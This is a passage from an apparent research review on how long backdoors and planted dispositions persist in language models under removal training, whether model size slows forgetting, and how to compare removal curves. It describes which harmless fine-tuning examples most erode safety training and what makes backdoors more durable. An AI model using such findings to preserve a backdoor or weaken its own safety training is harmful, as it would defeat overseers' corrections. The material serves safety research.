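Ji and colleagues derive elasticity by treating a language model as a program that compresses text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They consider a large dataset for pretraining, a small one for alignment and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning set grows, the model compresses the other two less well, and the decline for each is inversely proportional to its size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, compression of the alignment set worsens by roughly 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

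This explains why later training harms alignment more than general language ability. It fits the experiment on insertion dose less well, because if damage is inversely proportional to dataset size, a model trained on 10,000 positive examples should lose less than one trained on 1,000, as premise 2 predicts. The derivation also assumes that the model compresses all three datasets jointly, whereas in a persistence experiment the removal data come last. The theory therefore supports the idea that models are pulled back towards pretraining more than it supports the claim that more insertion training makes them return faster.

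In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three models at successive points in fine-tuning and trained each on the others' answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later model on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. They take this to mean that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327, and a lower loss can also mean that the earlier model's answers are easier to predict.

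#### Model size and the amount of pretraining

Ji and colleagues repeated the reversal with Qwen models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster at the start of negative training and more slowly afterwards. They found the same pattern with more pretraining when they compared versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

A larger model would therefore look less persistent in an experiment with a little removal training. This goes against a simple reading of the three-step argument, in which larger models start with a stronger behaviour and so keep more of it. It may also undermine the assumption of equal wear, because larger models may learn the negative examples faster too. With TinyLlama, more pretraining produced a similar pattern while the number of weights stayed the same, so the difference between the Qwen models may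 come partly from what they learned in pretraining rather than from their size.

#### Which examples cause the reversal

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the ordinary training examples that most erode safety training. They fine-tuned the same safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each one produced. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

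| Model | Before fine-tuning | Medium-gradient examples | Random examples | High-gradient examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

The high-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, unlike the longer answers these models usually give. These examples left the models' predictions closer to those of the pretrained versions than the medium-gradient examples did, as expected under elasticity. Still, the Llama model remained much closer to its safety-trained version than to its pretrained one, so any return was partial.

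Bach and colleagues studied safety training rather than a planted behaviour, but their design isolates the effect of the choice of harmless examples, which persistence experiments often leave open. The starting strength and the number of examples were the same for each model, yet the rate of harmful answers varied threefold depending on which harmless examples were used. An effect of that size could easily mask small differences in starting strength.

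### Strongly and weakly learned material in pretraining

People forget more slowly after more intensive review. Drawing on this idea, *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined how short periods of frequent repetition affect what a language model forgets later in pretraining. A model may well remember intensively learned material better at first and then lose part of that advantage, either because it forgets that material faster or because later text teaches it more of the weakly learned material.

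Their experiments with two datasets show that the second possibility can occur. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on about 13 billion tokens from one collection of text and then on about 49 billion from another. The model's perplexity on the first collection fell during the second stage, so by that measure it learned more of the first collection while training on the second. The collections had similar sources, and the model kept learning common words and patterns from the new text.

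Liao and colleagues also tested the model's recall of names and other specific items that were common in the first collection but rarer in the second. Recall dropped markedly when the text changed and recovered slowly. An average over all words hid this loss because most words are easy to predict and remain so.

A planted backdoor resembles the specific items more than the common words, since ordinary removal data rarely contain its trigger or response. A weak backdoor is therefore unlikely to catch up with a strong one through relearning. A weak disposition might catch up, because ordinary text can contain examples of it. If one model starts with a weak preference for profit and another with a strong one, commercial advice in the removal data could narrow or close the gap by strengthening the weaker preference.

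### Which kinds of strength slow removal

The probability of the planted response affects how hard the behaviour is to remove, even when the behaviour rate is already 100%. Zhan and colleagues' strength sweep and the Llama 70B checkpoints both support this, with removal data that did not contain the trigger. Both results could arise because a stronger backdoor starts with higher log-odds and loses them at the same rate as a weaker one, so neither shows that it loses them more slowly.

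Extra insertion data matters only if it changes the model. It raises the log-odds of the behaviour quickly early in training but may add almost nothing later, which would fit the results for the 15 backdoors on Llama 8B. Insertion dose is therefore a poor substitute for measuring strength directly, especially when the dose is far above the minimum.

A backdoor also lasts longer if it stays inactive without its trigger and if small weight changes do not disrupt it. The likelihood on triggered prompts measures neither property, and robustness to weight changes can affect persistence more than a large difference in log-odds does. If larger models tend to differ from smaller ones in these properties, matching their log-odds would not give them equivalent starting points.

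Support from earlier training may be another kind of strength. The group with the 15 backdoors replaced some of its triggers with open requests, such as "Please mention cats in your response". The models had learned to follow such requests before the experiment, and the behaviour survived removal better than it did with the usual triggers. Elasticity could explain this, since later training would have to work against a much larger body of earlier data. It also suggests that a planted disposition should last longer when it agrees with what the model learned in pretraining, whatever its measured strength.

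Premise 2 has weaker support for dispositions. Ji and colleagues found that more insertion can leave less of the behaviour after removal training that teaches its direct opposite. A large model that starts with a stronger disposition than a smaller model may therefore finish such training with one that is no stronger, or even weaker.

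## Whether model size itself slows forgetting

A larger model might keep a planted behaviour for longer than a smaller one even if the behaviour was no stronger at the start. Such a direct effect of size is the main alternative explanation to unequal starting strength. Zhan and colleagues' equation allows for it, because both sensitivity and compatibility could vary with size.

None of the experiments described so far planted a behaviour at equal strength in models of different sizes. Research on how models forget ordinary material, such as text, facts and skills, offers some indirect evidence, although the models in those comparisons often hadn't learned the material equally well to start with either.

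### A forgetting baseline that rises with size

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) measured how fast models memorise text and how much of it they keep. They trained models of six sizes, from 125M to 13B parameters, and counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it as the most likely continuation of the preceding text. The larger models needed fewer passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles to memorise 90% of it, even at the same learning rate. This supports premise 1 for plain text. When models were trained to fill in missing words instead, the smaller ones memorised faster at first but fell behind later.

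To measure forgetting, the group took a partly trained model, trained it once on a batch of held-out text, and resumed normal training. After each further pass through the normal data, they measured what share of the batch the model still had memorised. The share fell by around a percentage point per pass at first and then levelled off, changing by about a tenth of a point or less per pass near the end. They call its lowest value the *forgetting baseline*. This baseline rose with every increase in model size, and they concluded that larger models forget less.

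However, Tirumala and colleagues did not equalise initial memorisation. Each model saw the batch once, and a larger model probably memorised more of it. Stronger initial memorisation can raise the baseline even when model size stays the same. When they trained the 125M model on the batch several times before resuming normal training, its baseline rose by around a percentage point.

The later training also used smaller and fewer updates for larger models. The learning rate at 13B was a sixth of the rate at 125M, and each batch held four times as many tokens, so a pass through the data took a quarter as many updates. These differences could preserve more of the held-out text regardless of the number of weights.

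Another problem is that the baseline includes tokens that a model would have predicted correctly without seeing the batch. Larger models predict unseen text better, so their baseline would be higher even if every model forgot the batch completely. For example, a small model might correctly predict 30% of the tokens in unseen text and a large one 40%. Training on the batch might raise these figures to 45% and 60%, before they settle at 33% and 44%. The large model's baseline is then 11 points higher, although each model has kept a fifth of its gain. Subtracting the score of a copy that never saw the batch would remove 10 of those 11 points.

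Forgetting can also continue after memorisation reaches a level baseline. In the 1.3B model, perplexity on the batch kept rising after the share of memorised tokens had levelled off, so the probability the model gave to the correct tokens was still falling. The share of memorised tokens hid this change, and a behaviour rate near 100% can hide changes in a similar way. Some of the rise may have come from overfitting, because training on the same articles many times makes a model worse at predicting other text, whether or not it has seen that text before.

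### Weaker opposition from other training data

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the forces that preserve or erase a memorised text. They studied Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B parameters, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. At each saved copy, they simulated one training step and divided its effect on the memorised text among the sources of the update:

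change in loss on the text = sum of the influences of all sources

influence of a source = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

A source can be a single training example or *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the memorised text reacts to weight changes, and update size is how far the source moves the weights. Alignment is a cosine, which is positive if the source moves the weights in a direction that helps the model predict the text and negative if it moves them in a direction that erases the text. This approach is close to Zhan and colleagues' equation but averages the gradient over the whole path between the old and new weights, so the sum is exact for a full step rather than approximate for a small one.

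For each model, Eichin and colleagues sampled 32 memorised sequences that appeared more than five times in the training data and 32 that appeared five times or fewer. A sequence counted as memorised if the finished model could reproduce its second 32 tokens exactly from the first 32. In the 1B model, other training data and weight decay both counteracted memorisation of the frequent sequences, mainly in the lowest layers. This effect was much weaker for the rarer sequences. The researchers infer that the frequent sequences need repetition because other training keeps overwriting them.

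Weight decay opposed memorisation less as models grew, and in the largest ones it slightly favoured memorisation on average. The group attributes the finding that larger models forget less to this, but says its results contradict the finding that larger models memorise faster. If both conclusions are right, larger models retain text better without having learned it faster, as we would expect if size itself slowed forgetting.

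The alignment measure suits this question fairly well. Like gradient compatibility, it does not depend on the length of the gradient on the text, so unequal starting strength should distort it less than it distorts an accuracy score. There are still several reasons for caution:

- The group sampled the sequences separately for each model, from those that the model had memorised by the end of training. The models were therefore tested on different texts, all of which had survived.
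- Alignment is only one of three factors. A larger model could meet weaker opposition and still forget as much if its memories were more sensitive to weight changes.
- The simulated steps left out momentum (the part of an update carried over from earlier steps) and used an estimate of another part of the optimiser's state.
- The group presents the trend with size in charts and does not estimate how large it is.

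Size could also matter if larger models store a behaviour redundantly. In the same study, zeroing the weights of a single attention head (one of the many small units that move information between tokens) in the 1B model left it able to reproduce only 6 of the 64 memorised sequences, with modest damage to its other predictions. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4B and above, and the group suggests that larger models may have several copies of the mechanism. This could make a planted behaviour harder to remove, because training would have to disable every copy. But the search covered only three layers of each model, and removal training changes many weights at once, so the absence of a single critical head is weak evidence about persistence.

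### Larger models that seemed to forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite trend in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained BLOOMZ models from 1.1B to 7.1B on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and composing headlines, and tested the models' older abilities after each task. They measured forgetting as the percentage fall from the starting score, averaged over the five stages. On a broad knowledge test, forgetting nearly doubled from the smallest model to the largest.

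The test has four options per question, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The last column of the table gives the percentage by which each model's score would fall if it ended at exactly 25%.

| BLOOMZ size | Knowledge score before | Knowledge score after | Reported forgetting | Fall if the model ended at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| 1.7B | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% | 13.0% |
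| 3B | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| 7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 24.4% |

All four models ended within about a point of guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger ones seemed to forget more because they started higher and had further to fall. This is the same artefact as in the three-step argument, but it works in the opposite direction. Because training continued until every model was close to guessing, the stronger start made the larger models look more fragile instead of more resistant.

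A comparison of two models of the same size supports this explanation. BLOOM and BLOOMZ both have 7.1B parameters, but BLOOMZ has had extra training on instructions. BLOOM's score fell from 29.4% to 24.8% and BLOOMZ's fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. Reported forgetting was higher in BLOOMZ (18.4% against 13.5%).

On reading comprehension, the models stayed above the 25% expected from guessing. This makes it possible to ask what share of each model's above-chance score survived:

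| BLOOMZ size | Reading score before | Reading score after | Reported forgetting | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 36.8% | 27.3% | 18.0% | 19% |
| 1.7B | 42.7% | 30.1% | 24.3% | 29% |
| 3B | 48.3% | 31.4% | 27.6% | 27% |
| 7.1B | 48.8% | 33.1% | 26.8% | 34% |

The smallest model forgot the least by the reported measure but kept the smallest share by the other measure. The same scores can therefore support either conclusion about size, depending on how one adjusts for the starting level.

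Starting scores do not explain everything in the study. Final reasoning scores still rose with size, from 42.0% at 1.1B to 49.2% at 7.1B, so reasoning had not fallen to a common floor across model sizes. In another family, mT0, the 3.7B model started higher on reasoning than the 1.2B model but finished lower, falling from 48.6% to 38.4% while the smaller model fell from 45.4% to 40.2%. A higher starting score cannot by itself explain a lower final score, so the larger mT0 model seems to have lost more, though this is only one pair of models.

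Training history can also strongly affect how much a model forgets. LLaMA 7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on the knowledge test, while Alpaca 7B, a version of LLaMA with further training on varied instructions, fell from 39.3% to 29.9%. Researchers comparing released models of different sizes could mistake a difference like this for an effect of size.

### The same trade-off at three sizes

A percentage fall after a fixed amount of training also doesn't account for how much each model learned. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) avoided this problem by plotting new learning against retention. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach chemistry questions to Qwen 2.5 models of 3B, 7B and 14B. They trained many copies with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, then tested each copy on the new task and on older abilities such as general knowledge, coding and following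 instructions. For each size, they drew a curve through the copies that retained the most at each level of new-task accuracy.

The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes. No model reached high accuracy on the chemistry questions without losing a substantial part of its earlier performance. Shenfeld and colleagues list Luo and colleagues among earlier works that found less forgetting in larger models, but Luo and colleagues reported more forgetting in larger models.

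This is the best evidence here against a large direct effect. Searching over settings makes it less likely that one learning rate happened to suit one size, which was a problem in the Llama and Qwen backdoor experiments. Comparing the models at equal new-task accuracy also prevents a model from looking durable only because it has learned little. But the comparison covers one task and less than a fivefold range of sizes. It also measures something slightly different from a persistence experiment that fixes the number of removal examples. If a larger model reaches a given accuracy with fewer examples, it will have forgotten more after the same number of examples, even though the trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting is the same.

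Another result in the study suggests why the number of weights might have little effect on forgetting. Forgetting closely followed the *KL divergence* between the original and trained models on the new task, which measures how far training shifted the probabilities of the model's answers. In a small image-classification experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. If the same relationship held at every size, size would affect forgetting only by changing how far a model's answers have to shift.

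Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same new-task accuracy, because it made smaller shifts. But the comparison of model sizes used only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show whether size affects forgetting under reinforcement learning, the method in the original *Sleeper Agents* comparison.

### Slightly less forgetting across released models

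*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. Other developers had already released most of these models. The paper counts the individual questions that a model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards. An average score can hide these losses, since learning one fact offsets forgetting another.

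They also subtracted the losses that guessing would produce and calculated the most that each model could forget:

maximum forgetting = (k × starting accuracy − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options per question. Applying the formula to Luo and colleagues' knowledge scores gives about 3% for the smallest BLOOMZ model and 11% for the largest, so the largest model had nearly four times as much knowledge to lose.

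Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot somewhat less after specialisation in code or mathematics, instruction tuning, and training on a small number of worked solutions. They describe the difference as marginal in two of these three cases. With large amounts of reasoning data, no single factor explained the results. Larger OpenThinker models seemed to forget less, but they also came from different releases.

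The artefact in Luo and colleagues' results cannot explain this trend. Forgetting here is measured as a share of all the questions, so a model that answers more of them correctly at the start can forget more, yet the larger models forgot less. The trend could instead arise because larger models start with wider margins on the questions they answer correctly. If two models both answer a question correctly, one by a wide margin and the other barely, the same training may change only the second model's answer. Larger models would then forget less without any direct effect of size.

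Randomness in the answers could produce the same pattern. The group sampled the models' answers, so a model could be right once and wrong the next time without having changed. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each four-option question correctly, both before and after training. It will be right and then wrong on 16% of the questions, and the correction for guessing removes only 1.3 points of that. A model with a 95% chance will be right and then wrong on about 5%, so it will seem to forget less, although neither model has forgotten anything. Real models answer some questions more consistently than others, so the distortion is probably smaller, but it favours larger models.

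Some of the measured forgetting came from how the models answered rather than from lost knowledge. Several models trained on code answered with a program or ignored the required format, and adding few-shot examples (sample questions and answers) to the prompt recovered much of the apparent loss. The developers may also have chosen different training settings for different sizes, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size.

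### What carries over to planted behaviours

Model size seems unlikely to have a large direct effect on the forgetting of ordinary material, at least for broad abilities under supervised fine-tuning in models between 3B and 14B parameters. Larger size may still protect slightly against forgetting, but stronger initial insertion, better general prediction or gentler training would produce the same results that favour such an effect. No study here estimates the effect of size at equal initial strength.

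These results apply best to incidental removal. In targeted removal, larger size could itself speed forgetting if larger models learn the correction faster, which would fit the steeper early fall in Ji and colleagues' elasticity experiments.

Backdoors probably most resemble the frequently repeated text that Eichin and colleagues studied, because experimenters usually insert a backdoor with hundreds or thousands of similar examples. The model retained those texts through pretraining while it kept seeing them, whereas removal training normally contains no further insertion examples. If the weaker opposition in larger models also applies to backdoors, it would slow their decay but probably not stop it.

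The forgetting baseline is a poor guide to backdoors. Tirumala and colleagues' held-out text came from the same source as the training text, so later training kept reinforcing what the two texts shared, just as it reinforced the common words in Liao and colleagues' experiment. Later training rarely reinforces backdoors this way, and the one that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama 3.1 8B showed no sign of a substantial floor.

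Dispositions are more like the broad abilities in the 2025 studies, which later training may also reinforce by accident. If the trade-off in *RL's Razor* extends to dispositions, a larger model would lose as much of a planted preference as a smaller one when learning the same new task. But what the new task teaches can conflict directly with a preference, whereas learning chemistry does not require a model to forget how to code.

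## Comparing removal curves that start at different levels

Several of the experiments so far recorded the behaviour rate at points throughout removal. When models start at different levels, the shape of these curves can help show whether the behaviour lasted longer in one model because it started stronger or because it was removed more slowly. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they asked whether people forget well-learned material more slowly or just have more of it to forget.

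### The dispute over human forgetting

Slamecka and McElree (1983) had people learn verbal material to a lower or a higher standard and tested them after delays of up to five days. The gap between the two groups stayed about the same at every delay. They concluded that forgetting does not depend on how well people learned the material.

Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, objected with an analogy from physics. Suppose two lumps of the same radioactive substance weigh 10 and 20 units, and both decay at the same proportional rate. The gap between them shrinks, so the gap alone would suggest that the larger lump decays faster. But if the decay constant is 1 per day, the larger lump weighs 10 units after 0.69 days, and from then on it decays exactly as the smaller one did from the start.

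Loftus therefore proposed comparing the curves *horizontally*, by the time each takes to fall from one level to another, rather than *vertically*, by the gap between them at a given time. If the amount learned has no effect on forgetting, one curve should be the other shifted to the right.

Krueger's 1929 data illustrate the method. One group practised a list for 150% of the trials needed to master it, and the other for 200%. Recall fell from 4.65 items to 2.05 in 3.0 days in the first group and 4.1 days in the second, so the extra practice apparently slowed forgetting. Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments.

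The horizontal method also avoids a problem with comparing vertical gaps, which depend on the scale of measurement. Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, gives the example of a test score equal to the square root of memory strength. Two curves that stay a constant distance apart in test scores would then get closer together in strength. A curve takes the same time to fall between two levels on either scale, because rescaling moves its points only up or down.

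#### Replies to Loftus

Slamecka replied that the horizontal method compares memories of different ages. If one group starts at 10 items and another at 8, the first group's memories are older by the time they fall to 8. Under a rule Jost proposed in 1897, the older of two equally strong associations fades more slowly. The slower forgetting in Krueger's data could therefore come from age as well as from extra practice.

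Bogartz (1990) proposed a looser definition of forgetting that does not depend on the amount learned:

performance = m[g(O) × e^(−f(T))]

Here O is the amount of learning, T is the time since learning, and m, g and f are functions that always increase. Loftus's definition is the special case in which f(T) is proportional to T. Bogartz allowed f to rise faster at some times than at others, as long as it was the same for everyone. Under this looser definition, existing data did not rule out equal forgetting. However, Wixted showed that one of the datasets Bogartz used was also compatible with models in which more learning slows forgetting.

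Loftus and Bamber (1990), in *Learning-Forgetting Independence, Unidimensional Memory Models, and Feature Models*, argued that the horizontal test can also check whether a single number describes the state of a memory. If it does, forgetting must retrace the route taken in learning, like climbing back down a ladder. If two or more numbers are needed, forgetting may take a different route. Curves that are not horizontally parallel rule out the single-number account. Loftus and Bamber accepted Bogartz's point that Loftus had offered no proper statistical test, since experimenters measure how scores vary at a fixed time, not how the time taken to reach a fixed score varies.

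The dispute was partly about what "faster forgetting" means. Wixted compared two invented curves, one falling from 10 items towards 4 and the other from 5 towards 1. The upper curve loses more items per day at every moment, so its forgetting is faster by that measure. But it takes about 1.4 days to fall from 5 items to 4.5, compared with 0.3 days for the lower curve, so its forgetting is slower by Loftus's measure. Both curves lose half of what they will eventually lose in 1.4 days, so they are equal by half-life. Wixted concluded that these results do not conflict because they describe different properties of the curves.

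The question is still open. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022) followed Slamecka and McElree's approach in four experiments and reached the same conclusion. They also warn that equalising the initial performance of different groups adds its own confounding variables.

### Two kinds of decay in the invented example

In the invented example, removal training lowered the log-odds by 2 points per 1,000 examples, from starting values of 4 and 8. Removal training might instead halve the log-odds every 1,000 examples, which is proportional decay, as in radioactive material.

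| Removal examples | Subtracting 2: small / large | Gap | Halving: small / large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 8 | 4 | 4 / 8 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 / 6 | 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 / 4 | 4 | 1 / 2 | 1 |
| 3,000 | −2 / 2 | 4 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 |

Model size has no effect of its own on removal under either kind of decay. From level 4 downwards, the large model's curve matches the small model's whole curve, shifted 2,000 examples later under subtraction and 1,000 later under halving. Comparing the curves vertically, at the same number of examples, gives different answers for the two kinds of decay. The gap stays at 4 under subtraction, which suggests equal removal, but shrinks under halving, which suggests that the large model loses the behaviour faster.

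(Halving the log-odds would never bring the behaviour rate below 50%. A more realistic version would halve the distance to some much lower level, and the large model's curve would still match the small model's after a shift.)

The vertical gap in behaviour rates is even more misleading. Under halving, it grows from 2 percentage points to 10 and then 15 before falling to 11, while the gap in log-odds shrinks throughout.

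If size directly slowed removal, the large model's delay relative to the small one would grow as the level fell. For example, if 1,000 examples remove 1 point of log-odds from the large model and 2 from the small one, the delay is 4,000 examples at level 4, 5,000 at level 2 and 6,000 at level 0. A growing delay therefore suggests that size itself slows removal, whereas a constant delay points to a stronger start.

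#### No need to know the starting strength

This method suits backdoors well because it doesn't require knowing how strong each backdoor was while its behaviour rate was stuck near 100%. The experimenter waits until both rates have fallen, then counts the examples each model takes to go from one chosen rate to a lower one. In the first version of the example, both models take about 2,200 examples to go from 90% to 10%. Counting from the start of removal would include the 2,000-example difference again.

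The two levels should not be too close to 0% or 100%, where the curve is flat and a small error in the measured rate becomes a large error in the number of examples. With 100 test prompts and the removal speed in the example, chance alone shifts the apparent 50% crossing by roughly 100 examples. The shift is about 170 examples at 90% or 10%, and about 360 at 98% or 2%.

The curves must also overlap. If an experimenter stops removal while the large model is still above the small model's starting level, the curves share no range to compare. The experimenter needs enough measurements within that range too. Canale measured the models at every checkpoint, but the checkpoints grew further apart as training went on, so many runs would give only a rough estimate of the crossing point.

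### Same level, same future

The horizontal comparison assumes that two models at the same level will follow the same removal curve from then on, however they reached that level. Loftus thought this assumption would often fail for people who learned in different ways, such as by forming mental images or by repeating words. The same caution applies to comparing backdoors inserted by full fine-tuning with those inserted by LoRA.

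Language models can violate the assumption even when the insertion method is the same. The Llama 70B models whose behaviour rate dipped and then recovered passed through the same rate twice, once on the way down and once on the way up, so that rate did not determine what happened next. Souly and colleagues' crossing decay curves are another example.

#### Slamecka's objection in a training run

A large model that has fallen to the small model's starting level is, in Slamecka's terms, older, because it has already trained on thousands of removal examples while the small model has seen none. If it has largely fitted the removal data, the remaining examples will change it less. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter, since their backdoor barely weakened during more training on familiar data but almost vanished during training on new data. The large model would then seem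 to resist removal only because it had little left to learn from the data.

A falling learning rate can create the same illusion. Suppose removal speed is proportional to the learning rate and falls linearly from 2 points of log-odds per 1,000 examples to zero over 8,000 examples. The small model starts at 4 and takes about 1,070 examples to reach 2. The large model starts at 8 and takes about 1,660 examples to go from 4 to 2, because the learning rate is lower by the time it reaches 4. The difference looks like a direct effect of size, although both models follow the same rule.

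Bogartz's uneven clock is useful here because the experimenter knows the learning rate at each step. Plotting the log-odds against the sum of the learning rates so far, instead of the number of examples, makes the two curves parallel again. Canale avoided the problem by keeping the learning rate constant. Correcting for the learning rate does not solve the problem of familiar data, which is harder to measure.

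#### Differences between prompts

A behaviour rate also combines many prompts, and the behaviour may be stronger on some than on others. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) similarly argues that the share of items a person can recall depends on where the strengths of the individual memories lie relative to a recall threshold, so the share need not fall at the same rate as the memories fade.

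Greedy decoding creates such a threshold in a language model. Suppose the log-odds follow a bell curve across prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 in the small model and 3 in the large one, and every 1,000 removal examples lower the log-odds on each prompt by 2. The behaviour rate then takes about 640 examples to fall from 90% to 50% in the small model and about 1,920 in the large one. The log-odds fall at the same rate in both models, but the large model's prompts cross the threshold over a longer period because their log-odds are more spread out. Tracking the log-odds on each prompt would show that the rates are equal.

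One way to test the assumption is to compare models of the *same* size that start at different strengths. If their removal curves match after a shift, the horizontal method is probably safe for that behaviour and training method, at least within that size. The Llama 70B copies saved at different points during insertion would allow this test, but their dips and recoveries suggest that their curves would not match.

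Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Copies that had studied some material more intensively started ahead, and the others tended to catch up during further pretraining, except that very intensive study left a lasting gap. They likened this to the human curves that Loftus described. But catching up is a vertical observation, meaning that it compares how much the copies retain at the same point in pretraining. The amounts left in two radioactive lumps of different sizes also converge, even though both decay at the same proportional rate. To find out whether intensive study slowed or sped up forgetting, one would have to compare how long each copy took to fall through the same range of retention.

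### One pair of models, opposite rankings

Many experiments report only the rates before and after removal, so the loss can be expressed in more than one way. In an invented example, a large model falls from 98% to 80% and a small one from 60% to 45% after the same removal training.

| Measure | Large model | Small model | More persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 18 | 15 | Small |
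| Share of the starting rate kept | 82% | 75% | Large |
| Log-odds lost | 2.5 | 0.6 | Small |
| Growth in the share of prompts without the behaviour | 10 times | 1.4 times | Small |

Both measures describe the data correctly, but they imply different ideas of equal removal. In percentage points, a fall from 98% to 83% equals one from 60% to 45%, since both are 15 points. Luo and colleagues instead used the share kept, by which a fall from 98% to 49% equals one from 60% to 30%, since half remains in both cases.

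Log-odds are a better default measure for a planted response, because Zhan and colleagues' equation implies that the log-odds of strong and weak backdoors fall at the same rate, other things being equal. But the equation covers only one small training step, so equal changes in log-odds may not take the same amount of training over a whole run.

The horizontal method can't rank the models here because the large model never fell to 60%. It makes sense to keep training the large model until it does, and then count how many more examples it takes to reach 45%.

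### Canale's target relative to the starting rate

Some researchers adjust the target instead of the curve. Canale did this in an exploratory check, which was not preregistered, of how much training it takes to correct false answers. Before any correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest chose it 12% of the time. The target was 10% for every model, so the largest had almost reached it at the start.

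Canale therefore replaced the fixed target with half of each run's own starting rate. The exponent relating compute to model size rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The main analysis gave −0.05 because it also required the model to meet the target at the next checkpoint.) Over the roughly 150-fold range of sizes, the largest model needs almost a hundred times fewer examples than the smallest if the exponent is 0.09, and about nine times fewer if it is 0.57.

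Much of the larger models' apparent advantage therefore depended on how close they started to the target. They began with less of the unwanted behaviour, which made them look easier to correct. This bias is the opposite of the one in the three-step argument, in which a more strongly planted behaviour would make larger models look harder to correct.

The check does not show how much of the remaining advantage comes from size itself. The interval around 0.57 runs from 0.10 to 1.00, which is too wide to tell whether larger models need far fewer examples than smaller ones or about as many. Canale also cautions that the check cannot separate the effects of pretraining, faster learning of the correction and the difficulty of the last errors. In the Qwen3 family, the conclusion that compute grows more slowly than model size still held under the relative target, so the weakening may be partly specific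 to Qwen2.5.

Halving the starting rate also requires a different amount of change in each model. The fixed target required a log-odds change of 2.3 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. The relative target required changes of 1.1 and 0.8, which are much closer but still favour the larger model.

The same issue affects one of Canale's checks. For the habit of agreeing with the user, Canale set the target halfway between each model's starting rate and 50%, and the exponent barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.70. This does not establish that the starting level was unimportant, because the new target still required about ten times as large a change in log-odds from the largest model, which started at 96%, as from the smallest, which started at 61%. For risky stated dispositions, where starting rates hardly varied with model size, the exponent went from 0.48 to 0.44, as one would expect if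 there was little to adjust.

A relative target would barely reduce the delay between models if the backdoor starts near 100% in all of them. In the invented example with constant subtraction, half the starting rate is 49.1% for the small model and just under 50% for the large one. The small model reaches its target after about 2,020 examples and the large one after about 4,000, so nearly all of the 2,000-example delay remains.

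### Adjusting for how much each model learned

*Analysis of covariance* is a statistical method that compares groups while adjusting for another measured quantity. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it in a study of whether models that accept both audio and text forget a fact about a piece of music, such as its mood, more easily when given a written description of the piece than when given the recording.

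They first trained each model on correct answers through both routes and then on contradictory ones. In all four models, answers given from the text worsened more. But if the models had learned more through text in the first stage, they also had more to lose. To separate the two, the group calculated a gain and a loss for each test item and route:

gain = score after learning − score before learning

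loss = score after learning − score after contradictory training

loss = μ + β_route × (1 if text, 0 if audio) + β_gain × gain + ε

μ is a constant and ε is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. β_gain is how much the loss rises with each extra point of gain, and β_route is the difference between text and audio for items with the same gain. In the first of three runs with one model, β_route was 0.057, slightly above the unadjusted difference of 0.054. The scores measure how similar the model's answer is to the correct one. Differences in gain therefore did not explain why the text route lost more, at least on the assumptions of the equation.

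An equivalent for model size would be:

loss = μ + β_size × log N + β_strength × starting strength + ε

β_size would then estimate the direct effect of size. Starting strength is a better choice here than gain, because removal begins from the level the model has reached, including any strength it had before insertion.

#### What the equation assumes

The equation assumes that each extra point of starting strength adds the same amount to the loss at every level and model size. This assumption holds in log-odds for both versions of the invented example. Under subtraction, either model loses 6 points after 3,000 removal examples, so β_strength is 0. Under halving, either model loses seven eighths of its starting log-odds after the same number of examples, so β_strength is 0.875. β_size is correctly 0 in both cases.

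Adjusting for the starting rate is little better than not adjusting when behaviour rates start near 100%. Under subtraction, the two models start at almost the same rate but lose 86.3 and 11.9 percentage points. The small difference in starting rate cannot plausibly explain so large a difference in loss, so an experimenter would attribute nearly all of it to model size.

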